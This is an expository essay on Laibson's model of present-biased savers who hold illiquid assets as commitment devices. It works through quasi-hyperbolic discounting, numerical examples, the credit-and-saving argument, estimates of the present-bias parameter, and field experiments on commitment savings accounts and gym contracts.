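# Laibson's "Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting": illiquid assets as commitment against present bias

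## The model: a saver who locks wealth away from later selves

David Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) models a saver who does not trust her own future decisions. She gives extra weight to the present and knows she will keep doing so, so she puts her wealth into assets she cannot spend immediately. The paper also bears on an older puzzle in rational choice theory about why anyone would want fewer options.

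The model starts from a familiar behaviour. A person wants to begin an aggressive savings plan next year, but when next year comes, she wants to put off the sacrifice for one more year, even though her income and needs are what she expected. Economists call it dynamic inconsistency when a person ranks the same two future options differently once their date arrives, despite having learned nothing new. Someone who planned to exercise but stays home with a twisted ankle need not have inconsistent preferences. By the definition in *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018), her preferences are inconsistent only if what she wants today differs from what she earlier wanted for a day when her ankle hurt.

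The title refers to the fable of the goose that laid golden eggs, whose owner, impatient for the gold, kills it and finds nothing inside. Laibson compares the goose to assets such as a house, a pension or a savings bond. These yield substantial benefits over many years, but an owner who tries to get everything out immediately takes a loss. Laibson's saver is attracted to them partly because she can't easily reach the money next year and squander it, though investors normally count this illiquidity as a defect. The asset gives her commitment, a restriction on her own future choices that she takes on for its own sake and not for a tax break or a higher return.

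### Where the parts came from

Laibson built the model from ideas that had been available for decades. The oldest comes from Robert Strotz, who asked in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956) whether a person who had made the best possible consumption plan would stick to it if she were free to reconsider. He found that she generally would not, even if everything turned out as she expected.

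The trouble comes from discounting future events by how far away they are. Strotz's example is a glass of champagne next September 26. Its importance to me stays the same as the date approaches if I care about it because that day is my birthday, but changes if I care less about it because it is months away. Strotz proved that discounting by distance leaves plans intact only if the rate is constant. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1956 as in 1957, so a decision made in 1956 still looks right a year later. Under any other pattern, a person who sees the conflict coming may pay to bind herself, and Strotz thought people did so through Christmas clubs and other savings schemes with poor returns. He also guessed that people usually overvalue what is close, which is why they so often postpone their resolutions.

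Psychologists later found evidence for that guess, first in animals and then in people. A hyperbola fits how their subjects discount delayed rewards better than a constant rate does. In the simplest version, a reward at delay x counts for 1/(1 + kx) of its value. If k is 1 per year, the first year of delay removes half of the value, the second removes a third of what remains, and the eleventh removes only a twelfth of what remains by then. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, the best-known advocate of this view, cites scores of experiments that show this pattern and argues that it gives people reason to mistrust their future selves.

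The experiments are numerous, but their evidence is indirect. Typically a subject prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but in the same session prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting*, observe that researchers tend to assume the same subject would switch to the $100 if brought back to the laboratory after 30 days. That follows only if she discounts in the same way at every date. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, stress a second difficulty, which is that theories of discounting are about when people enjoy or suffer things, not when they receive money. A subject who isn't short of cash can take whichever payment is worth more and spend when she likes, so her choice is little guide to her patience. They cite one experiment that compared money with unpleasant work and found present bias (extra weight on what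 happens now, beyond ordinary discounting) only for the work.

O'Donoghue and Rabin have a better argument against the constant rate, one that doesn't rely on experiments. If somebody cares just 1% more about today than about tomorrow and discounts at a constant rate, the 1% compounds, and she gives a day one year from now a weight of 0.99 to the power 365, or 0.026. Nobody discounts next year that heavily, so any noticeable impatience over a day or a week must be specific to the short run.

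Laibson's formula came from Phelps and Pollak's *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (1968), which applied it to generations. They called a generation perfectly altruistic if it weighs its own consumption against its successor's exactly as it weighs any later generation's against the next. A less altruistic generation gives its own consumption extra weight, then discounts all later generations at a steady rate. The economist Kenneth Arrow revived the idea, describing generations that recognise a duty to treat all generations equally but do not feel bound to sacrifice themselves completely to it, so that saving becomes a game between them.

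Fels and Zeckhauser (2008) derive the bonus in *Perfect and total altruism across the generations*, which grew out of their 1968 work. They assume that each generation cares about the whole well-being of later ones, including those generations' concern for their own successors. This assumption leads to the same formula and implies that perfect altruism is impossible. They note that the mathematics applies equally well to one person whose selves at different periods of life care about each other. The philosopher Jon Elster applied the formula to an individual in 1979, according to Frederick and colleagues, and this use became popular among economists after Laibson's 1994 dissertation.

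### The formula and the reversal

Write uₜ for the utility that a person gets at date t. Her total utility, as she sees things at that date, is

Uₜ = uₜ + βδuₜ₊₁ + βδ²uₜ₊₂ + βδ³uₜ₊₃ + …

The parameter δ (delta) is the ordinary long-run discount factor, which applies again for each further period of delay, while β (beta) applies once to everything in the future. The discount rate is constant when β = 1, and the person has present bias when β is below 1, with a lower β meaning a stronger bias. Laibson called this quasi-hyperbolic discounting because it copies the main feature of the hyperbola (a steep drop at first, then a gentle slope) while keeping nearly all the convenience of a constant rate. Many economists, including O'Donoghue and Rabin, now think it describes people better than the true hyperbola, though they admit that hardly anyone has tested the two against each other.

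A person with β = 0.6 and δ = 1 can have 100 units of utility at date 1 or 130 units at date 2. At date 0 both lie in the future, so she multiplies both by 0.6. This makes the 100 worth 60 and the 130 worth 78, and she prefers to wait. At date 1 the 100 is in the present and counts in full, while the 130 is still worth 78, so she now prefers the 100.

The same thing happens whenever the earlier benefit is smaller than the later one but larger than β times the later one. Ericson and Laibson apply this to exercise, which has an immediate cost c and a later health benefit b. If c is less than b but greater than βb, the person will skip the gym today and sincerely intend to go tomorrow.

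β had no effect on the choice at date 0 because it multiplied both sides and cancelled. Present bias therefore doesn't affect how a person judges any trade-off that lies wholly in her future, and Laibson's model depends on this.

Whether a saver acts against her present bias depends on how well she foresees it. A sophisticated person foresees it fully. A naive person doesn't foresee it at all, and believes that from tomorrow she will act on today's long-run preferences. A partially naive person knows she has a problem but underestimates it. Strotz distinguished sophistication from naivety but formally worked out only the sophisticated case, and Laibson also assumes full sophistication. *Doing It Now or Later* (Rabin and O'Donoghue, 1999) shows that sophistication reduces procrastination over unpleasant tasks but makes people take one-off pleasures even earlier, since they cannot trust themselves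 to hold out for a better moment. The golden eggs argument requires at least some sophistication, because a saver who foresees no present bias has no reason to lock her wealth away from her later selves.

### The 1997 model

Laibson's saver lives from date 1 to a known final date T and holds two assets. One, x, is liquid, and she can spend it whenever she likes. The other, z, is illiquid. If she sells it or borrows against it, she receives the money one period later. Both assets earn the same gross return R per period. Laibson says his qualitative results hold without equal returns, but the assumption simplifies the argument. Because z pays no more than x, a saver with β = 1 has no reason to favour it, so a saver who does favour it must want the restriction.

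Every date follows the same sequence. The saver works, and her assets earn their return. She receives her labour income y and gets access to her liquid savings, Rx. She then decides how much to consume. Finally she divides whatever remains, including the illiquid wealth, between x and z for the next period. Her consumption c must satisfy

c ≤ y + Rx,

where x is the amount that she left liquid one period earlier. The illiquid asset does not appear on the right-hand side, and that absence is the whole commitment device. By choosing how much to hold in x today, the saver sets a ceiling on what she can consume tomorrow.

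Neither asset can go below zero. A negative z would be a loan without collateral, and no lender would make one, because the borrower would have no incentive to repay. The rule against a negative x takes more explaining. If the saver could set x below zero, she could force tomorrow's self to save part of tomorrow's wages, and her commitment problem would be over. In practice this would be a contract with an outsider: tomorrow I hand you $5,000, you deposit it in my illiquid account, and if I fail to pay I owe you a penalty. Laibson gives two reasons for excluding such contracts. Tomorrow's self would want to renegotiate, and with a known final date the arrangement unravels backwards from the end. And American courts generally would not enforce it. US contract law lets the parties fix damages in advance if the sum reflects a loss that the injured side is likely to suffer, but not if the sum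 is merely a penalty to deter breach. The outsider in this contract loses nothing when I fail to pay. He therefore has no loss to recover, and the threat is empty. (A mortgage does force saving of a sort, as Laibson concedes, but its payments don't rise and fall with the borrower's income.)

The delay on loans is just as important. Laibson (1996), in *Hyperbolic Discount Functions, Undersaving, and Savings Policy*, had ruled out commitment altogether because credit markets would undo it. If I gave my wealth to bank A in exchange for annual payments, my later self could borrow against those payments from bank B. In the 1997 model, that later self would still have to wait a period for the cash. Laibson's explanation of falling American saving depends on lenders removing this wait.

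The saver has a different utility function at each date, so one cannot predict her behaviour by maximising a single lifetime utility function. Laibson follows the usual practice of treating her as a series of selves, one per date, who play a game against each other. Self t controls only consumption and the division between x and z at date t. The solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each self does the best it can by its own preferences in every situation that might arise, given that all later selves will do the same. If the game has a last date, one can find the equilibrium by reasoning backwards from that date.

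Theorem 1 states that, under a restriction on income, this game has exactly one such equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the last self spends all remaining wealth, and the self before it makes sure that all of it is liquid in time. Four conditions, P1 to P4, determine the rest of the equilibrium.

- P1: A self never spends a dollar now that it would value more at some later date, since it can always save the dollar.
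- P2: If a self values an extra dollar now above a dollar at any later date, then it has already spent all the cash it can reach.
- P3: If a self expects the next one to consume more than it would like, it leaves the next one no liquid wealth at all, so x = 0.
- P4: If a self expects the next one to consume less than it would like, it locks nothing away, so z = 0.

P1 and P2 would hold for any saver who faces a limit on borrowing. P3 and P4 reflect the saver's strategy towards later selves, and β does not appear in either of them. When self t divides its wealth between x and z, it has already consumed, so it is only splitting resources between date t + 1 and the dates after that. All of these dates lie in the future, so β cancels, as it did in the choice between 100 and 130. Self t + 1 applies β to the same split and would like to consume more than self t allotted it. From the second date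 onwards, every self reaches the limit its predecessor set and spends exactly its cash on hand, y + Rx.

The restriction on income, which Laibson labels A1, requires that no self earn so much, compared with later selves, that it would want to save part of its wages. With logarithmic utility and δR = 1, this means income must always stay between some floor y and y/β. Laibson reads the experimental evidence as implying a one-year discount rate of at least one third, which puts β at no more than 2/3. At β = 2/3, income may vary between y and 1.5y, and a lower β widens the band. This allows for good and bad years, but not for a wage that stops at retirement.

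### Three dates, worked through

A simplified example shows the mechanism. It has three dates, logarithmic utility, R = δ = 1 and β = 0.6, and the saver starts with wealth of 100. The example falls outside A1 because the saver has no labour income at some dates.

Suppose first that she has only the liquid asset and that her utility is logarithmic. Self 3 spends whatever is left. Self 2 weighs its own consumption at 1 and self 3's at 0.6, so it spends 1/1.6, or 62.5%, of what it inherits. Self 1 can foresee this but cannot change it. It weighs its own consumption at 1 and each later self's at 0.6, so it spends 1/2.2 of the total. The three selves therefore consume 45.5%, 34.1% and 20.5% of the total, respectively.

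Self 1 dislikes how that path divides consumption between dates 2 and 3. It weights the two dates equally and would like to consume the same amount at each, which the illiquid asset lets it arrange. It consumes 45.5 as before, leaves 27.3 in x and puts 27.3 in z. Self 2 would like to spend 34.1 but has only 27.3 available, so it spends all of that. It can start a sale of z, but the money arrives only at date 3.

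| | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid asset only | 45.5 | 34.1 | 20.5 |
| With the illiquid asset | 45.5 | 27.3 | 27.3 |
| With the illiquid asset, 35 of the 100 arriving as income at date 2 | 40.6 | 35.0 | 24.4 |

Self 1 would need about 1.8% more wealth to give up the lock willingly, a modest amount for a fairly strong bias. Self 2 would rather not have had the lock. The illiquid asset restrains only the selves who come after the one that buys it, so self 1 consumes 45.5 with or without it. Asked at date 0, the same person would have wanted to consume 33.3 at each date.

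The 1.8% also assumes that self 1 is sophisticated. A naive self 1 with only the liquid asset would consume 45.5 and expect self 2 to split the rest evenly, so he would see no value in the illiquid asset. Self 2 would in fact spend 34.1 of the remaining 54.5. Under logarithmic utility, a sophisticated saver with only the liquid asset would consume the same amounts, so the two savers would differ only in what they would pay for the illiquid asset. A partially naive self 1 who expected a future β of 0.8 would value it at about 0.3% of wealth.

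Suppose instead that only 65 of the 100 is on hand at date 1, and the other 35 arrives as income at date 2. Self 1 can't lock away income that hasn't been paid yet. Self 2 will therefore have at least 35 to spend, which is more than self 1 would like, so P3 applies and self 1 leaves it no liquid savings. Self 1 spends 40.6 of its 65 and locks up the other 24.4 for date 3. Self 2 spends its 35, and would have spent 37.1 if it could. The lock's value to self 1 falls from 1.8% of wealth to about 0.4%.

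A small increase in date 2 income can make self 1's consumption jump. When that income is 36, self 1 consumes 40 and locks away 24. When it is 37, self 1 stops restraining self 2, consumes 45.5, and lets self 2 divide the rest freely, which brings back the path of 45.5, 34.1, 20.5. Self 1's consumption rises by more than five, although total wealth is unchanged and only one unit of it has moved from date 1 to date 2. In a longer game, each earlier self would have to plan around such jumps, and the ordinary method of comparing marginal utilities would fail. Laibson imposed A1 to exclude these jumps.

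## Laibson's case: what illiquid wealth explains about saving

American households hold most of their wealth in illiquid assets, the kind Laibson's saver would choose. At the end of 1994 they owned domestic assets worth $28.5 trillion, and by his count over two-thirds of that was illiquid. The illiquid assets included $5.5 trillion in pension funds and life insurance, $4.5 trillion in houses, $3.0 trillion in land, $2.5 trillion in unincorporated businesses, $2.5 trillion in cars and other durable goods, and at least $1 trillion in smaller categories. The count excludes Social Security, which is also illiquid.

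These holdings are weak evidence that people want to restrict their own spending. Families need homes and cars even if they have no trouble controlling what they spend. Pensions receive tax relief, and assets that are hard to sell may pay higher returns to compensate. Laibson acknowledges such motives. His balance-sheet figures show that savers who want commitment can easily find it, but his argument that people use it depends on evidence of how they spend.

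### Spending that follows income

In the standard life-cycle theory, a household spreads its resources over its lifetime, so a change in income that it expected should not affect its spending. Laibson cites a series of studies that found spending did rise and fall with predictable changes in income. Many of the studies found this even among households with large savings.

His model reproduces the pattern. In his example, income alternates between 1 in good years and 0.8 in bad years, on top of 2% annual growth. The saver has β = 0.6, earns 4% on her assets and starts with illiquid wealth of three times a good year's income. Before a good year, she leaves herself no liquid savings, but she can't lock up wages she hasn't yet received, and she spends them all when they come. Before a bad year, she releases a little of her illiquid wealth, which raises her spending to about 0.92. She can't release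 much more, because the wealth has to last through all the bad years to come and no self adds to it from a good year's wages. Relative to trend, her income is 20% lower in bad years and her consumption is about 8% lower. When Laibson regresses consumption growth on income growth, he gets a coefficient of 0.40. The life-cycle theory implies a coefficient of zero, since she knew all these wages in advance.

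Other economists had explained without present bias why spending follows income. In Christopher Carroll's buffer-stock theory, impatient households keep only a small reserve against bad luck, so their spending can't stray far from their income. Orazio Attanasio and Guglielmo Weber attributed much of the pattern to demographic changes within households. Laibson's model improves on the buffer-stock theory in explaining the wealthy. In most models, people who discount heavily enough to spend in step with their income also accumulate less capital than the real economy has. In Laibson's model, a β below 1 makes spending follow income, while a separate parameter, δ, set at 0.98, gives the economy a capital stock of about three years' output, the historical American figure.

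The model may also help explain why people spend more of some kinds of extra money than others. Richard Thaler collected evidence that people's marginal propensity to consume (the share of an extra dollar that they spend) is close to one for current income, close to zero for future income, and somewhere in between for assets they already own. He argued that people keep separate mental accounts and follow a rule of thumb for each. Laibson gets a similar result from a fully rational saver. This saver spends all of an extra dollar in cash, because her earlier self left her with less cash than she wanted. An extra dollar of illiquid wealth does not change her spending today, but over the longer run, with logarithmic utility, she spends a fraction 1 − δ of it each period, or about two cents a year.

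Laibson's explanation and mental accounting conflict when an asset is easy to sell but its owner thinks of it as savings. In one of Thaler's examples, people hardly change their spending when their share portfolio rises in value, but workers spend an unexpected bonus at once. Mental accounting explains this difference better. Owners can sell listed shares within days, so Laibson's saver should treat the gain much like the bonus unless the shares are in a pension plan.

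Laibson's model also predicts that Ricardian equivalence fails, even for a rich saver. According to that doctrine, a government that cuts taxes and borrows the difference will not raise household spending, because households save the money to pay the higher taxes that must follow. Laibson's saver, however, cares about when cash arrives as well as how much she will get in total.

### Easy credit and the fall in saving

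Laibson's boldest claim is that credit cards helped to bring down American saving. The argument compares two steady states, in which output, capital and consumption all grow at the same rate g. Write ρ for relative risk aversion, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as a person gets richer (ρ = 1 is logarithmic utility). With the illiquid asset in place, the steady state satisfies

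exp(ρg) = δR.

There is no β in this equation, because β cancels whenever a self decides how much illiquid wealth to release. Instantaneous credit, the ability to borrow against illiquid wealth and spend the money in the same period, changes this. Each self can now trade its own consumption against the future, and the condition becomes

exp(ρg) = βδR + (1 − β)δ exp(g).

Laibson assumes that the United States began with the lock, a 4% interest rate, 2% growth and capital worth three years' output. The first equation then gives exp(0.02ρ) = 1.04δ. Putting this into the second and dividing by δ leaves

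1.04 = βR + (1 − β)exp(0.02).

For β = 0.6, the last term is 0.4 × 1.0202, or 0.408. R is therefore 0.632/0.6 = 1.053, and the interest rate rises from 4.0% to 5.3%. In Laibson's economy, capital earns 36% of output and depreciates by 8% a year, so the capital-output ratio is 0.36/(r + 0.08), where r is the interest rate, and it falls from 3.00 to 2.70.

| β | Interest rate with instantaneous credit | Capital-output ratio with instantaneous credit | Payment needed to accept instantaneous credit, as % of a year's output |
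|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.9% | 1.81 | 69.6 |
| 0.4 | 7.0% | 2.40 | 29.5 |
| 0.6 | 5.3% | 2.70 | 9.0 |
| 0.8 | 4.5% | 2.88 | 1.6 |
| 1.0 | 4.0% | 3.00 | 0.0 |

The timing seemed to fit Laibson's suggestion that easier credit lowered saving. In 1970, 16% of American families had a credit card that different shops would accept, and by 1989 54% did. J. C. Penney became the first big retailer to take such cards in 1979, cash machines spread in the early 1980s, and Laibson dates the typical family's access to instant credit to the mid-1980s. Personal saving averaged 7.3% of disposable income from 1946 to 1984 and 5.3% from 1985 to 1994. National wealth fell from an average of 3.2 times annual output in the earlier period to 2.8 times in 1994.

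This is one episode in one country, and much else changed in the 1980s. Laibson considers another explanation, that a larger share of national income was reaching consumers as cash, through higher interest payments and government transfers. His model can explain why they spent the cash, but he finds this explanation unsatisfying because it doesn't explain why more cash was reaching them.

By Laibson's own numbers, easy credit also explains only a small part of the two-point fall in saving as a permanent change. In an economy growing at 2%, net saving must equal 2% of the capital stock to keep the ratio of capital to output steady. At β = 0.6, that is 6.0% of output before the change and 5.4% after it, a difference of only 0.6 percentage points. The rest of the fall would have to be temporary, while households run their wealth down to its new level. Aggregate figures also wouldn't reveal present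 bias as the cause, because with logarithmic utility, savers with β = 0.6 and instantaneous credit end up with the same capital as unbiased savers whose δ is 0.969 instead of 0.981.

Later evidence is inconclusive. The official personal saving rate kept falling until the mid-2000s, which fits Laibson's argument. It then rose after the 2008 financial crisis even though Americans still had credit cards, but by then lenders had become stricter and households had losses to recover.

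The last column of the table gives the welfare cost, which is the one-time payment that would make a saver willing to move from the economy with the lock to the one with instantaneous credit. For β = 0.6 this is 9.0% of a year's output, or about 3% of her wealth. Laibson measures the cost from the point of view of the self who is present when the switch happens. This self gains because it can spend more at once, but loses because every later self can do the same. The loss is larger than the gain at every value of β below 1 in the table. If β is close enough to zero, the gain is larger, since a self who cares about almost nothing but the present is glad to spend nearly everything now.

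### What the model leaves out

One of four gaps Laibson admits is that his saver never builds up wealth. In equilibrium she consumes at least her whole wage in every period, so she must have started with her assets. He replies that most people who spend less than they earn do so through pension contributions, mortgage payments and other obligations, which the model could include. He suggests adding a 30-period mortgage or letting liquid savings go somewhat below zero. Letting savings go below zero would readmit the forced-saving contracts he had excluded because courts won't enforce them. The mortgage is the better fix, since a lender who has handed over money can sue for repayment.

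Unlike most people, the saver also ends every period with an empty bank account. Laibson would fix this by adding sudden needs for cash, so that the saver keeps a reserve. This is sensible, but it borrows the main assumption of the buffer-stock theory.

The other gaps concern different sources of self-control. Some people rely on willpower or personal rules. Laibson tried to model these in 1994 and found many possible equilibria, some better than others for every self, with no settled way to choose among them. Other people get commitment from marriage, work or friendship, which can bind them far more flexibly than a savings bond. People with these sources of self-control would lose less from easy credit than the table implies.

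### Measuring β from household balance sheets

Several of these problems are less severe in a richer model with uncertain income, credit cards and retirement. *Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle* (Laibson, Lee and colleagues, 2007) uses such a model to estimate β from what households own and owe. The 2023 revision puts β at 0.50, δ at 0.99 and relative risk aversion at 1.3. Its simulated households keep some cash. They spend 45% of a $2,000 windfall within a year at age 25 and 16% at age 55, whereas the saver in the 1997 model would spend all of it.

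The data come from the Survey of Consumer Finances for 1989 to 2013 and cover cardholding households whose head finished high school but not college. For each of four age groups between 21 and 60, the researchers matched the share of households carrying card debt from month to month, the average size of the debt, and the average wealth of households with and without it. Among those aged 51 to 60, 66% carried a balance, yet these borrowers had wealth of 4.2 times average income. They paid about 12% in real interest on their cards while holding assets that the researchers assumed returned 5%. A low β explains why these households borrowed even though a high δ led them to accumulate wealth.

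When Laibson and colleagues fixed β at 1, meaning no present bias, the model matched wealth reasonably well but had only about a quarter of households borrowing, against 66% to 81% in the data. When they estimated β instead, 55% to 59% borrowed, which is still too few. A formal test rejects both versions, though the present-biased one fits much better. Mixing patient and impatient households, all with β = 1, produces plenty of borrowers, but those in their fifties own only about half a year's income in wealth instead of four years'.

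These results depend on the researchers' assumptions about illiquid assets. The illiquid asset in their model resembles a mixture of a house and a pension. Its owner gets a 5% annual return from using it, as a homeowner does by not paying rent, while liquid savings earn 2.8%. An owner who sells early loses a share of the proceeds that declines with age, from 44% at age 30 to 25% at 50 and 6% at 70. For the young, this loss is much larger than the 10% penalty on American retirement accounts. If owners can't withdraw at all, the estimate of β falls to 0.39.

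Interest rates matter even more. In 2014, Greg Kaplan and Giovanni Violante built a model in which households without present bias borrow heavily while owning illiquid assets, which they hold for the return. In that model, credit cards charge 6% and illiquid assets return 6.3%, so borrowing to keep the assets costs nothing. When Laibson and colleagues put those rates into their own model, β came out at 1.02, and the version with β fixed at 1 fitted the data better than the present-biased version had with a 12% borrowing rate. The case for present bias therefore depends on the interest rate borrowers actually pay. Laibson and colleagues have the stronger position here, because they took the 12% from Federal Reserve data, after allowing for inflation and bankruptcies, whereas Kaplan and Violante chose their borrowing rate to make their model reproduce the amount of borrowing.

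Even if β is 0.5, people may not be buying illiquid assets to restrain themselves. The households in the main estimate are naive, and they buy the illiquid asset because it pays more and because they wrongly expect not to need the cash. Laibson and colleagues get similar estimates for sophisticated households, who also value the asset because it restrains their spending. Peter Maxted, one of those colleagues, has proved that the two types consume identically in a closely related model. Balance sheets like these are therefore evidence of present bias, but they can't show whether anyone wants the restraint.

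### The value of cash in an emergency

The saver in Laibson's 1997 model knows all her future wages and needs, so she never regrets having put money out of reach. Laibson concedes that access to cash in an unforeseen emergency might offset the losses in his welfare table. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) model a saver who expects to be tempted and to learn only later how badly she needs money. She must decide in advance which of her future options to remove.

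Her spending looks the same whether it comes from need or temptation. Let θ measure how much she needs to spend in the first of two periods. In advance, with δ = 1, she wants to maximise θu(c₁) + u(c₂), but when the time comes she will maximise θu(c₁) + βu(c₂). Only the ratio θ/β affects her choice then. With β = 0.6 and an ordinary need of θ = 1, she behaves like an unbiased person whose need is 1.67. A rule that allowed withdrawals "only in emergencies" would therefore have to rely on her own account of her need.

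Amador and colleagues find that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. A saver locks away a fixed amount and decides freely about the rest. When her need is slight, she saves more than the minimum, and when need or temptation is strong, the minimum prevents her from saving less. Laibson's division of wealth between a liquid and an illiquid asset does much the same. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of Amador and colleagues' other results and showed that the best arrangement can also involve penalties that destroy some of her wealth, known as money burning.

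A government can return early-withdrawal penalties to the population instead of burning the money. In *Optimal Illiquidity*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2023) ask what savings accounts it should then set up. If everyone has the same β, a single account with an early-withdrawal penalty π of about 1 − β is nearly ideal. A person who withdraws a dollar receives 1 − π of it. She undervalues the future by the factor β, so if 1 − π equals β, the penalty reduces the benefit of withdrawing by the same proportion as her bias reduces the value she places on the retirement money she gives up. She then withdraws only when her need justifies it. The match is exact if an extra dollar in retirement is worth the same to her however much she has, and close otherwise. At β = 0.6, the best single account is worth as much to the average household as 2.8% more wealth. No scheme could achieve more than 2.9%,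 so adding a completely illiquid account would help very little.

The answer changes when people differ in β and the government can't tell them apart. With β spread evenly between 0.2 and 1, the best single account yields a gain of only 3.6%. Two accounts, one fully liquid and one that nobody can touch before retirement, yield 6.1%, almost the maximum. Heavily biased people would pay a moderate penalty and overspend anyway. For households with β = 0.2, the complete lock is worth as much as a wealth increase of about 30%. It costs unbiased households, who sometimes need the money, the equivalent of 0.23% of their income.

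Adding a third account with a moderate penalty hardly helps. In the model, the best penalty for that account is 13%, close to the 10% on American retirement accounts, and households withdraw 90% of the money early. Americans under 55 take out about 40 cents for every dollar they put into their retirement accounts. Beshears and colleagues warn against concluding that the American system is ideal, since their model has only two periods and everyone in it has the same income. They also exclude present bias (β) when judging welfare, whereas Laibson's table includes it by using the current self's preferences. Their households are naive and would not choose to lock money away, so the government makes the deposits for them.

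## Do people choose illiquidity to bind themselves, and does it help?

Household balance sheets can't show whether people want to restrict themselves. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson argue in *Commitment Contracts* (2009) that finding out requires evidence about people's motives as well as their choices. Economists have therefore offered people accounts and contracts that do little except restrict them.

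The best-known offer, which Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin described in 2006, let households in the Philippines open an account that blocked withdrawals until a chosen date or until they had saved a chosen amount. Of those offered the account, 28% took it, and savings rose by 81% on average. But John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, notes that half of the clients never made another deposit after the first, and that only six of the 62 who chose a target amount reached it within a year.

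People may also want a locked account to protect their money from others. In Kenya, Pascaline Dupas and Jonathan Robinson found in *Why Don't the Poor Save More?* (2013) that a safe place to keep money was enough to raise health savings by 66%. Earmarking the money helped only if it was for emergencies, or if friends and relatives often asked the saver for a share.

### How strict a lock do savers prefer?

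Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2019) ran a more direct test in *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits*, with 1,045 American adults in two online experiments. Relatives could hardly see any of the accounts, so participants had little reason to use them to hide money from family.

In the first experiment, 495 people decided how to divide $50, $100 and $500 between two accounts, and a lottery determined which sum they received. One account paid 22% a year and allowed unrestricted withdrawals. The other restricted withdrawals until a date the participant chose, up to a year away. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one version of the restricted account, and the versions differed in interest rate and penalty for early withdrawal. The table gives the average share of the money put in the restricted account.

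| Early withdrawals from the restricted account | It pays 21% | It pays 22% | It pays 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% penalty | 28% | 39% | 58% |
| 20% penalty | not offered | 45% | 61% |
| Not allowed | not offered | 56% | 60% |

The middle column matters most because its restricted account pays no more interest than the liquid one. The level of deposits in that column is weak evidence that people want commitment. The researchers called the restricted account the "Goal Account" and told participants it could help them reach their goals, so some people may have used it to please the researchers, and others may not have cared which account they used. But neither explanation accounts for the rise from 39% to 56% as the restrictions tightened, since participants didn't know that others were offered stricter or looser versions. A saver who foresees no present bias gains nothing from a higher penalty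 and loses more if she needs the money early, so if she deposits anything, she should deposit less as the penalty rises.

A sophisticated saver should deposit more. Take the earlier three-date example, in which self 1 leaves 54.5 to its successors and would like them to split it evenly. Self 2 has β = 0.6 and will break into the locked account if the cash it gets after the penalty is worth more to it than the date 3 consumption it gives up. A 10% penalty can protect up to 21.8 for date 3, a 20% penalty 23.4, and a penalty of 40% or more the full 27.3. Self 1 locks away only what the penalty will protect, because anything beyond that would just incur charges. Beshears and colleagues show that deposits still rise with the penalty in many cases where the saver is unsure of her future needs. (People who find temptation unpleasant even when they resist it might also prefer the stricter account,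 so the rise doesn't prove that anyone's preferences are inconsistent.)

When the restricted account pays an extra point of interest, the size of the penalty makes almost no difference to deposits. Beshears and colleagues infer that the sample also contains many people who are naive or have no present bias. These people ignore the restricted account when it pays the same as the liquid one. The extra interest attracts them, but they deposit less as the penalty rises. Sophisticated savers deposit more, which roughly offsets this decrease, so the share deposited in the restricted account stays near 60%.

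Only four of the 214 people offered 23% chose a date within the first two weeks, which doesn't fit this account. A saver who only wanted the extra interest should have set the earliest possible date, which would have given her the higher rate with almost no restriction. Beshears and colleagues suggest that participants felt exploiting the rules would be misbehaving. That is plausible, but if so, a wish to follow the spirit of the rules affected choices even in the condition meant to reveal who cared about the interest.

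The second experiment, with 550 new participants, paid 22% interest on every account. Participants put 46% of their money into the restricted account when early withdrawals carried a 10% penalty, and 54% when they were banned. When people could use both restricted accounts, they put 34% into the one with the ban and 16% into the one with the penalty. A fourth version allowed early withdrawals to anyone who declared a financial emergency, without checking the claim. It attracted 45%, no more than the account with the 10% penalty.

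This experiment also tested whether the restrictions worked. After everyone had chosen, the researchers gave about half of the participants their chosen division and put all of the others' money in the liquid account. After 100 days, those who had received their choice had kept about seven percentage points more of their money in the accounts. The researchers could not see whether these participants had drawn down other savings instead. The sums were also small windfalls. In the first experiment, a complete ban on early withdrawals attracted about as much extra money as an extra percentage point of interest, but on $100 that point is only a dollar a year.

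### Do people know what they are buying?

Evidence from gyms gives less support to the idea that people choose commitment because they understand their own self-control problems. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered 1,248 gym members contracts with no financial upside. Many members accepted contracts to go more often, and these contracts increased exercise. But about half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less, and a self-control problem gives no reason to want both.

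Acceptance also had little to do with how inconsistent the members were, or believed they were. When the researchers gave people information that made them more aware of their inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell, though under the simplest account of sophistication it should have risen. The researchers estimated that offering the contracts left members worse off on balance, and that a fixed subsidy for each visit would have produced the same average change in exercise more efficiently.

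Careless choices like these could explain why people in savings experiments put so much money into restricted accounts, but not why they put in more when the penalty is higher. The two sets of results are compatible if some savers understand the restriction and many others accept it without much thought.

John's experiment in the Philippines shows how people who are only partly aware of their present bias can choose badly. John offered a new savings account to a random half of 913 people in low-income areas. Clients had to make fixed deposits every week or two, and if they stopped, they paid a penalty to charity, the size of which they had chosen themselves. Of those offered the account, 27% took it, and 55% of these defaulted, losing between 150 and 300 pesos, or about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came immediately after the account was opened.

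Most clients either stopped after the opening deposit or finished their plans, whereas bad luck would have caused some to drop out in the middle. John thinks many had set their penalties too low. Suppose that a deposit lowers utility by 100 units when it is made and raises it by 120 later. A saver whose β is 0.6 but who expects it to be 0.8 thinks she will value the benefit at 96 when the deposit is due, so an immediate penalty of 5 looks sufficient. When the time comes, she values the benefit at only 72, so she skips the deposit and accepts the penalty. The penalty would have had to exceed 28 to make her deposit.

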